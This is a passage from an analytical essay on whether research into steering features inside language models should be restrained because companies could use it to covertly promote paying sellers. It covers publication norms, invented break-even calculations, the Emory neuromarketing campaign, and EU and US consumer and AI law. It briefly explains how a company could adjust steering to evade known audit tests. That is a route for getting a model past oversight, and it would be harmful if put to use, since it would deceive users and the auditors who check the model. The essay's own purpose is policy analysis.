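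Hidden promotion fits their description rather well, because it relies on people trusting advice that seems sincere. A public warning that chatbots might be steered would have the same weakness as a general notice about sponsors. On this point, their framework supports restraint.

But the framework also considers what each side would know without the publication. A publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to use it but couldn't have worked it out themselves, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". A large AI company with its own interpretability team is mostly above that zone. A shop that rents a chatbot is below it, since it can't access the activations. The businesses in between run an open model with a few engineers, and they would benefit from a released SAE and working code. Most outside auditors are in the same position, which weakens the case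 for restraint. A university lab or a regulator can use a published method but would struggle to invent it, or to pay for training a large SAE.

Shevlane and Dafoe use Facebook as an example of a well-equipped defender. It employed many AI researchers and wanted to stop misuse on its platform, so it could probably discover what it needed without published research. With hidden promotion, the large company is the possible offender, and the defender may be a consumer group with two engineers. The same reasoning then favours publishing, because the company can manage without published research while the consumer group may need it.

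Shevlane and Dafoe reject one common excuse for publishing, that another group would soon publish the same thing. They think a researcher should ask which decision the whole field should adopt. This is fair, and it answers the argument that a single lab's silence would be pointless. But companies might still discover the method themselves, which Shevlane and Dafoe count as a reason why publication may matter less.

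Their framework also suggests a kind of restraint that would help auditors. Anyone with a copy of a detector can train a system to evade it. "Defending Against Neural Fake News", which introduced the fake-news generator Grover to study the threat, found that articles that slipped past its detector were harder to catch afterwards unless the detector was trained on many new examples. A company that knew exactly which questions an auditor would ask, and which features she would examine, could adjust its steering until nothing showed. Auditors therefore have good reason to publish how their methods work in general but keep the particular tests secret. This secrecy would make it harder for other people to check whether the tests are any good.

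### A break-even line

The case for restraint depends on how much the research adds to hidden promotion and how much of it the research helps to catch. Let p₁ be the chance that a user's chatbot covertly promotes a seller if the research continues, and p₀ the chance if it stops. Let c be the share of the harm that detection removes, thanks to the research. Assume for now that each case does the same harm, and that without the research nobody detects anything. Users are better off with restraint only if

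p₀ < p₁ × (1 − c)

The numbers here are invented. If p₁ is 0.30 and c is 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.24. If most of the cheating companies would have used prompts or further training without feature research, p₀ could be 0.28. That is above 0.24, so users would do better if the research continued. If hidden promotion depended on features, p₀ might be 0.10, and users would do much better under restraint.

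If secrecy lets a company keep its own methods and only outsiders lose theirs, the chance of hidden promotion in this calculation stays at 0.30, but detection disappears. Users are then worse off than with open research for any value of c above zero.

The inequality can also be turned around to find how much detection the research has to deliver:

c > 1 − p₀ / p₁

When p₀ is 0.28, the research is worthwhile if it removes more than about 7% of the harm. When p₀ is 0.10, it has to remove more than 67%, and no published test of auditing tools suggests a reduction close to that. The first case looks much more realistic because the substitutes for feature steering are strong. But removing 7% isn't trivial. If only one company in twenty lets an auditor inspect its live system, and those companies are no worse than the rest, even perfect tools would find only 5% of the hidden promotion. A full stop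 would then be slightly better, at 0.28 against 0.285.

The margins are so thin that small changes in the assumptions reverse the answer. In the earlier case, where p₁ is 0.30, c is 0.2 and p₀ is 0.28, the figure is 0.24 for research and 0.28 for restraint. If features made each case of promotion a fifth more harmful, because the bias was subtler, the figure for research would rise to 0.288 and restraint would be the better choice. Restraint would also be slightly better if auditors could remove 15% of the harm without feature research, by asking the chatbot the same question in different ways, because its figure would fall to 0.28 × 0.85 = 0.238.

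Nobody knows the real values well enough to choose between such cases. The calculation also leaves out everything else the research might bring, which is B in the earlier inequality. If stopping the research would reduce hidden promotion by only a percentage point or two, a fairly modest contribution to AI safety is enough to justify continuing. A defender of restraint has to show that p₀ is far below p₁, but the comparisons of steering with prompts suggest that it is not.

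### Whether reading can go ahead without writing

The most attractive compromise would allow research on reading features but discourage research on changing them. This would give auditors better tools without giving sellers better controls. Drechsel and Herbold's experiments, from September 2026, appear to offer some hope for this, because the methods that were best at reading features were not the best at changing them.

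The researchers wanted a single direction for a concept chosen in advance, so they built matched examples, such as the same sentence continued with "she" or with "he". They calculated directions from these examples in several ways. The simplest was to take the difference between average activations. Other methods used gradients, which measure how much a small change in each number inside the model would change its error in predicting a particular word. Gradients therefore contain direct information about what would make the model write "she". The researchers tested the methods on ten open models and 15 tasks, involving concepts such as gender, language and country.

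For reading, they measured how well a direction distinguished its concept from neutral text and, where there were any, from rival concepts. For writing, they measured how far a push changed the probability of the intended word:

writing score = (rise when turned up + fall when turned down) / 2

If a push raises the probability of "she" by 12 points and the opposite push lowers it by 8, the score is 10 points. Pushes were allowed only if they left the model's general score for predicting text at 99% or more of its normal level.

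The difference between average activations was the best method for reading, and gradients were best for writing. Averaging gradients instead of activations roughly doubled the effect of steering in the same part of the model, provided that the researchers picked a suitable layer. SAE features did worst at writing, with an average score of about 5 points. The most famous tool of feature research is therefore a weak way to control a specific word in these models, which fits the earlier comparisons with prompts.

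A rule that allowed researchers to publish methods that use activations but held back methods that use gradients wouldn't work. Every direction in the study could be used both to read the model and to steer it, including the one that was best for reading. Neural networks are also trained with gradients, so every company that trains a model already computes them. And Drechsel and Herbold have begun to combine the two approaches, with an exploratory method that reads with activations and writes with gradients. It beat some of their other methods but didn't consistently beat the simple averages.

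Auditors also need to change features, since they test a suspicious feature by turning it down. If researchers stopped improving methods for changing features, auditors would have a growing list of suspicious readings and no good way to check them.

A seller could also use the paper's method of matched examples. Pairs of sentences that differ only in which of two hotel chains they name might make it possible to steer a model toward one chain and not its close competitor. This might fail, because the study didn't include brands and measured the effect on a word at a specified point in the text, not on a whole page of travel advice. An auditor could use the same pairs to build a detector for that preference, so it is hard to see how the paper could have helped auditors without also helping sellers.

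A company can much more easily let outsiders read a model's features without changing them if the model stays on the company's computers. It can report feature levels to an auditor but refuse to let her change them, or let her change them only in a test copy. But these limits on access apply only to outsiders, so the company can still change the features itself.

### The campaign against brain scans at Emory

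Consumer advocates once tried to stop a line of research because sellers might use it to influence people. In 2002 BrightHouse, a marketing firm in Atlanta, announced a unit that would use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, to study how consumers judge products. The firm's clients had included Coca-Cola and Home Depot. The unit's chief scientist was Clinton Kilts, a psychiatry professor at Emory University and an expert on addiction. The scanner belonged to Emory's hospital. Journalists called the field neuromarketing and wrote about a search for the brain's "buy button".

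In December 2003 the consumer group Commercial Alert wrote to Emory's president. The group's director, Gary Ruskin, and five others signed the letter, which survives in a repost titled *Emory University asked to Halt Neuromarketing Experiments*. They demanded that Emory forbid BrightHouse, or anyone else, to use its property for neuromarketing research, and that it publish its ethics board's reviews of the experiments. They argued that marketing already contributed to obesity, smoking and gambling, that better marketing would make these worse, and that the research offered the public nothing in return. They also had a threat, because American rules on human subjects require the benefits of an experiment to outweigh its risks, and a university that breaks them can lose its federal research money.

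Ruskin then asked the federal office that protects research subjects to investigate, according to ABC News' *Finding the 'Buy Button'*. The New York Times (2004) reported that he also wrote to a Senate committee in July 2004, asking what would happen if marketers could see the brain activity behind people's choices and then trigger it.

The research behind all this was a single study of 13 volunteers, paid for with a $4,800 grant from BrightHouse, according to Emory's own account in Momentum's *Hey, What's the Bright Idea?*. The volunteers rated pictures of things like cars, dogs and vegetables, then looked at the ones they loved or hated while in the scanner. The pictures they loved activated brain areas involved in reward and sense of self. Kilts said that no buy button existed and that he wanted to change how businesses behave, not how consumers do.

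Officially, the campaign failed. *On Neuromarketing* (Rushkoff, 2004) reports that the government decided not to investigate BrightHouse and that the American Psychological Association's latest ethics statement didn't mention neuromarketing. In it, Ruskin calls the outcome "a total defeat for us". The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2005), a student newspaper, reported that the Senate committee hadn't responded.

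The attack may have achieved something unofficially. Sutherland (2004) noted that BrightHouse's unit dropped "Institute for Thought Sciences" from its name afterwards, and by the end of that year the unit said it hardly ever ran brain scans. Kilts left the company. *Neuro-Cola* (2008), a Stanford Law School post, reports that BrightHouse had shut down, and Samuel McClure, a neuroscientist who had worked on a well-known brain-scan study of Coke and Pepsi, believed that Emory had closed it because of the threats. But the post found no statement from either side, so the cause remains uncertain.

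Whatever happened at Emory, the field carried on elsewhere. Companies had already turned to other laboratories for scans of people watching film trailers and looking at sports cars. Some years later, Ariely and Berns wrote in *Neuromarketing* that brain imaging had recently become considerably more popular in marketing. Gregory Berns had been at Emory during the campaign, studying how other people sway our opinions. The pressure may have stopped one firm from using one scanner, which is roughly the effect to expect from a restraint that binds a single university.

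A campaign against feature research would have even less leverage. BrightHouse depended on a hospital's scanner and on a university with federal money to lose, whereas an AI company owns its model and the computers it runs on. Human-subject rules protect people in experiments, and a researcher who strengthens a feature in a language model has no human subject unless somebody reads the answers. But the fear about features is better founded than the fear about brain scans. Kilts could look at a brain but couldn't adjust it, so any influence would still have had to pass through an ordinary advertisement. A company that strengthens a feature does adjust something, though it is the adviser's output rather than the customer's mind.

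The protest may also have helped BrightHouse. *Reading the Consumer Mind* argues that the protest gave some credibility to a method that hadn't been shown to work. Campaigners who describe features as a secret way to increase sales could also give credibility to feature steering, which so far usually works less well than a well-written prompt.

Defenders of neuromarketing, like defenders of feature research, said their work could protect people. McClure suggested that if scans showed how vulnerable children and the elderly are to advertising, governments could pass laws to shield them. Four years later, the Stanford post found no sign that anyone had cited the research for that purpose. Feature research has a stronger claim, because researchers have already used SAEs to search models for hidden aims, with mixed results. But it is easy to promise to protect consumers, and nobody has yet used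 SAEs to catch a preference that someone paid for.

Ruskin and the other signatories had anticipated this defence. They wrote that it might become "remotely credible" if Emory and its researchers signed a promise, backed by stiff financial penalties, to use the work only for switching buy buttons off. Even then, they added, the prospect of controlling behaviour so closely had totalitarian implications that needed much more discussion.

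## Restricting the use instead of the research

The promise that Ruskin's group wanted from Emory would have limited how people used brain research without ending the research. A law could similarly forbid chatbot companies from accepting a seller's money to change an answer unless they tell the user. The law would apply whether a company made the change with a feature, a prompt or further training, so it couldn't avoid the rule by switching methods.

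Parts of such a law already exist. To test them, suppose a company runs a travel assistant, and a group of expensive hotels pays it to turn up the model's "luxury" feature. The assistant says nothing false and shows no advertising label, but it dwells on spas and sea views, and more people book the group's hotels.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems outright. According to the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, the ban applies only if four things are true:

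- A company sells the AI system, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they wouldn't otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The travel assistant clearly meets the first condition and probably the second. The Commission defines manipulative techniques as those designed to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, and contrasts them with persuasion, which is open about the system's objectives. Secretly turning up "luxury" for a paying hotel group isn't very different from one of its examples of manipulation, a system that secretly reads shoppers' emotions so that it can offer them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. The assistant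 isn't subliminal in the ordinary sense, since users can read every word, and most of the Commission's examples of subliminal techniques are things like images that flash by too quickly to notice.

To meet the third condition, a regulator would need evidence that the system was likely to change the choice of an average person in the group it targets. It wouldn't have to find a traveller whose choice had changed, or prove intent. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that lawmakers widened the original proposal to cover systems that distort behaviour unintentionally. An experiment like the one with sponsored e-books would be good evidence, but nobody seems to have run one with a steered feature.

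The case probably fails on the fourth condition. The Act doesn't define significant harm, and Denemark (2025), in *Regulating the Unseen*, calls the notion ambiguous. Suppose the steering leads two million travellers to spend an extra €60 each. Together they lose €120 million, and the Commission considers the number of people affected relevant. But it also says that the effect on each individual must be significant, and that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly. An extra €60 for a pleasant hotel is unlikely to meet that standard.

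The same technique could break the law when more is at stake, for example if an assistant pushed people into unsuitable mortgages. A related ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or economic situation, and the Commission mentions over-indebtedness as a possible case. A company that used the "luxury" feature to target people already deep in debt would therefore face a greater legal risk than one that used it on everybody.

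### Consumer law and the rules for platforms

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law on how businesses treat consumers, fits the hotel example better because it has no threshold of significant harm. Under the directive, a business misleads consumers if it hides the commercial purpose of its actions and this is likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise make. The European Commission notes that, under European case law, accurate information can mislead if a business presents it in a way that distorts the consumer's decision. So the company couldn't defend itself by pointing out that the hotels do have spas.

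This general rule seems to apply fairly clearly to the travel assistant. An authority would have to prove that the hotel group paid, that the payment changed the answers, and that the change was likely to affect an average traveller's booking.

The directive also blacklists some practices as always unfair, so an authority doesn't have to show that they affect consumers' decisions. One entry bans businesses from paying for editorial content in the media without making the payment clear. Another bans search results that conceal a payment for a higher ranking. Neither clearly covers the example. A private answer from a chatbot may not count as editorial content in the media, and the hotel group paid for warmer language, not a higher ranking. Turning up "luxury" would also tend to make rival hotels sound luxurious, so the company could claim that it had promoted a style of holiday rather than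 a client's product.

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label advertisements and identify who paid for them. But it regulates intermediaries, such as social networks and marketplaces, and a chatbot that writes its own answers may not be one. The Commission notes that companies other than intermediaries may offer chatbots. The operator of a very large search engine that included the assistant would have to assess whether the engine's advertising and algorithms contributed to systemic risks. A preference for one hotel group would probably be too small to count. The Act also bans interface designs that mislead users, known as dark patterns, but the ban excludes practices that the consumer directive already covers.

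### What American regulators have said

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5, a general ban on deceptive business practices. To prove deception, it has to show that a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning something that affects what the consumer does. Under its 2015 policy on native advertising, an ad can deceive by looking like independent content, even if every claim in it is true. Marketing Brew's *FTC continues to bang the drum about unfair AI practices* (2023) reports that Michael Atleson, an FTC lawyer, applied the same idea to AI when he warned companies not to put ads inside generated content without making clear that they are ads.

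The travel company would argue that it hadn't inserted an ad, because the answer contains no slogan or link, only a more enthusiastic description. A court might not accept this, since the hotel group paid for the enthusiasm, but the case would be less certain than one about an unlabelled link.

The FTC would have a much easier case against a company that had promised not to let advertisers influence its model's answers. OpenAI has made this promise about ChatGPT, so if it steered answers for a hotel group, it would have made a false statement about its product. If a company had promised nothing, the FTC would first have to show that users reasonably assumed its advice was independent. Public promises about ads therefore have some legal value even when nobody outside the company can check them.

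The FTC may soon make that assumption official policy. On 1 July 2026 it proposed a policy statement on AI companies that alter or steer their systems' outputs, where "steer" covers any method, not just features. The FTC reasons that these companies have presented their products as giving the best answer possible, so users don't expect hidden aims. The proposal also cites a finding that people accept AI answers unchecked more than 90% of the time, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC proposes policy statement on AI accuracy and ideological manipulation* (2026).

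Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes an FTC sentence that could almost describe the travel assistant. The FTC states that companies are likely to deceive if they steer outputs "toward unexpected objectives" and away from what users asked for or reasonably expect, unless they disclose this adequately. A vague notice about sponsors wouldn't be enough, because under the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company has to make clear that it is putting other objectives ahead of the ones consumers requested or would expect.

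But the proposal targets politics. The FTC (2026) announced it as a response to "ideological objectives", and cited a Colorado AI law as an example of a state forcing companies to alter their models. Lawyers have found broader language in the statement. Inside Privacy's *FTC seeks comment on proposed policy statement addressing AI accuracy* describes it as covering "ideological or other objectives", and Steptoe's *FTC proposes policy statement addressing AI accuracy under state AI laws* concludes that the developer's motive doesn't matter. If they are right, steering a model for money should be covered too. Even then, the statement concerns accuracy, and there may be no correct answer to which hotel somebody should book.

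The statement was still a proposal in September and may also never take effect in this form. Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, argues that the statement's central theory departs from the FTC's long-standing policy on deception, although he approves of the statement's distinction between deliberate steering and honest errors. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argues that the Constitution protects the choices behind a model and the answers it gives, and that a rule requiring disclaimers would compel companies to speak.

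The free speech objection seems strong against a rule about political slant but is weaker against one about paid promotion, because American courts protect advertising less than other speech and often let the government require factual disclosures in it. Free Press (2026), an advocacy group that also opposes the proposal, accepts that the FTC can act against deceptive claims about what a product verifiably does. A company that sells its advice as independent while secretly taking money to promote products would be making such a claim.

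### New laws on chatbots

State lawmakers have been working on chatbots, but much of their attention has gone to problems other than covert commercial influence. In October 2026, Pennsylvania passed a law that requires labels on misleading AI ads, with fines of up to $3,000 (Stanciuc, *Pennsylvania AI ads law*, 2026). It covers AI material that misleads people about the "nature, origin or authenticity" of what is for sale (MediaPost, *Pennsylvania Passes Bill Requiring Disclosure Of Misleading AI In Ads*, 2026). The travel assistant describes real hotels accurately but hides the reason for its enthusiasm, and this law doesn't seem to cover that.

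A Washington State law taking effect in January 2027 requires companion chatbots, which keep up a relationship with a user, to disclose that they aren't human. *Washington State Enacts First-of-Its-Kind Chatbot Disclosure Law* (Buckley, 2026) explains that the notice must appear at the start of each conversation and again every three hours. H.R. 7757, a bill in Congress, would require a similar notice and bar chatbots from posing as doctors or lawyers, according to IBTimes UK's *New Law Could Force AI Chatbots To Admit They're Not Human*. A company running a travel assistant could comply with both measures and still take money from a hotel group.

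The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills this year, so another may well deal with paid answers. On a related problem, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that the agency was preparing to ask companies how they use personal data to set prices, according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*. That study might reveal a hotel that charges richer people more for the same room, but not an assistant that sends them to a more expensive hotel.

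### Proving influence that nobody can see

An investigator would look at more than the answers travellers received. This matters because the obvious objection to all these rules is that a regulator can't enforce a ban on influence it can't see, and no traveller would complain after getting a polite answer and a comfortable room.

| What the investigator has to prove | Where the evidence could come from |
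|---|---|
| The hotel group paid | Contracts, invoices and staff |
| The payment changed the answers | Records of steering, and repeat runs with the steering off |
| The company didn't tell users | The answers and the company's published notices |
| The change was likely to affect bookings | Sales figures, or an experiment |

Only the second item requires anyone to examine the model. Regulators have handled this kind of secret before. American law has forbidden undisclosed payments for playing songs on the radio since 1960, although listeners can't tell from a song whether someone paid for it to be played. In 2005 New York's attorney general used Sony BMG's own emails to help win a $10 million settlement from the record company over such payments.

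A law could make the second item easier by requiring companies to record every steering setting, with its dates, strength, the reason for it and the name of anyone who paid. This would take little work, because a setting that applies to every conversation for a month needs only one entry. Liu and colleagues' idea of showing users each advertiser's strength level would need much the same records. The records would also have to cover prompts, token steering and the rewriting of finished answers, or companies would use those methods instead. Further training is harder to record because there is no setting to write down, so the company would have to track which training examples a sponsor had paid for.

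A company willing to hide a payment would presumably leave it out of the records too. The record-keeping requirement would still help, because an unrecorded setting is much easier to prove than manipulation. If an auditor found the live model adding a direction that the records didn't mention, that would be an offence, and the auditor wouldn't have to work out what the direction did or how many people it misled. Records can also settle who is responsible. The Straits Times reports Ferguson's claim that companies have described AI agents as acting beyond human control when reviews of the audit trails showed that the agents were following instructions.

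Repeat runs would measure the effect. If the group's hotels come first in a share s₁ of answers with the steering on and s₀ with it off, and each version answers n questions, the margin of error on the difference is about

1.96 × √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/n + s₀(1 − s₀)/n ]

If the shares were 30% and 12%, to use invented figures, and each version gave 1,000 answers, the difference would be 18 percentage points with a margin of error of about 3.5, so chance would be a very unlikely explanation. A smaller change, from 12% to 14%, would fall within the margin of error of about 3 points. With 10,000 answers from each version, the margin would shrink to about 1 point, and the change would be detectable. If the steering changes only how warmly the assistant describes each hotel, somebody has to score the warmth, which leaves more room for dispute.

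EFF objects that there is no "unaltered" model to compare with, because every model reflects its makers' choices. This is a serious problem for a regulator who wants to remove political bias, since nobody can agree on what a neutral model would be. In the hotel case, the comparison needs only the same assistant without the setting that the hotel group paid for. The objection does apply if the company has trained the preference into the weights, because there is no setting to switch off. An older version of the model might work for comparison, but it would differ in many other ways.

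### Staff who report and the size of the fine

Protecting employees who report hidden deals might do more than any of this. In the earlier example, one company in twenty let auditors in, and they found the promotion 30% of the time. The chance of exposure was 3.4%, and better tools for the auditors raised it only to 4.9%. If better protection for staff instead raised the chance of exposure without an audit from 2% to 10%, the total would be

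0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 11%

These numbers are invented too, but the reason for the difference applies generally. Every company that hides a deal has employees who know about it, whereas few companies may let auditors in.

A higher chance of being fined could make cheating unprofitable if the fine is large enough. Under EU consumer law, when several countries act together against a practice, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's yearly turnover in those countries. For a company with €10 billion of turnover there, that is €400 million. A 3.4% chance of paying it costs €13.6 million on average, and an 11% chance costs €44 million. If the hotel deal earned the company €30 million, cheating would be profitable at a 3.4% chance but not at 11%. A fine of $3,000, the maximum in Pennsylvania, would not deter such a company even if detection were certain.

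EU law protects employees who report breaches of consumer law or of the AI Act. American protection is patchier. California's 2025 law on advanced AI protects staff who report catastrophic risks, which don't include a bias towards expensive hotels. An employee who knew about the hotel deal would have to rely on more general laws, and might reasonably decide to keep quiet.

### Who can demand to look inside

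Regulators already have considerable power to demand information, though they have used little of it to investigate paid answers. The FTC opened a broad investigation of AI companies in September 2026. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the subpoenas seek documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with some marketing and privacy materials. The marketing materials could include promises about ads, but the reports give no sign that investigators are asking about hidden promotion. Nothing obvious in Section 5 would stop them from asking.

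Regulators may not want to restrict this use. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* describes the agency under Ferguson as less aggressive towards business, although it has kept up cases against Meta and Amazon. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September does little to help. The same report describes it as a pledge to put in place safety systems against dangers like cyberattacks and chemical weapons, so an auditor working under it would not be looking for payments from a business such as a hotel. Asked whether the accord was binding, President Trump said it was "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

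In Europe, national authorities enforce the AI Act's bans, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them. Companies that break the bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models directly, but mainly to check whether their makers are meeting their duties under the Act or to investigate systemic risks. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms and search engines must pay for a yearly independent audit. None of these powers was designed for paid answers, and the hotel example falls mostly under consumer law. Consumer authorities can demand documents and trace payments, but it is much less clear whether they can make a company run its live model with the steering switched off. The power to require this is probably the most useful one a new law could add.

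### Licensing the tools

A law could ban covert promotion and also restrict steering tools to stated purposes, such as safety testing. Similarly, the European Commission already expects companies that supply AI systems to forbid banned uses in their contracts. These companies may also have to act on misuse they become aware of when a customer runs the system on their platform. A business that sells steering as a service, as Goodfire did, could see which features each customer strengthened.

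The licensing body couldn't tell what a setting was for from the setting alone. A hotel group might turn up "luxury" in the chatbot on its own website, where every visitor knows whose chatbot it is. The same feature at the same strength in an independent travel assistant would be covert promotion. To tell the two apart, the licensing body would have to find out who was paying and what the users knew, which enforcing a ban on covert promotion would require anyway.

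Like other restraints on the research, a licence would also burden university labs and small auditors more than a company that can build its own tools. American regulators are moving away from this approach. In 2024 the FTC acted against Rytr because customers could use its AI writing tool to produce fake reviews, but the agency has since set the order aside. In *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, DiResta describes this as a retreat from legal theories that might burden innovation, while the agency continues to pursue companies over their own deceptive claims.

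The AI Act separates research from use in a more workable way. It exempts research and testing done before a system reaches the market, and the Commission gives research into how people respond to deceptive AI as an example of permitted work. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. A lab could therefore study how a "luxury" feature affects people's choices on a simulated booking site, but a travel company couldn't claim the exemption for a trial of the feature on a tenth of its customers, even if it called the trial research.

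Suppliers of hosted steering tools could still play a modest role. They could require each customer to state a purpose in writing, and could store that statement with a record of the settings the customer used. A dishonest customer would lie about the purpose, but an investigator could compare the statement with what the hotel group had paid for.
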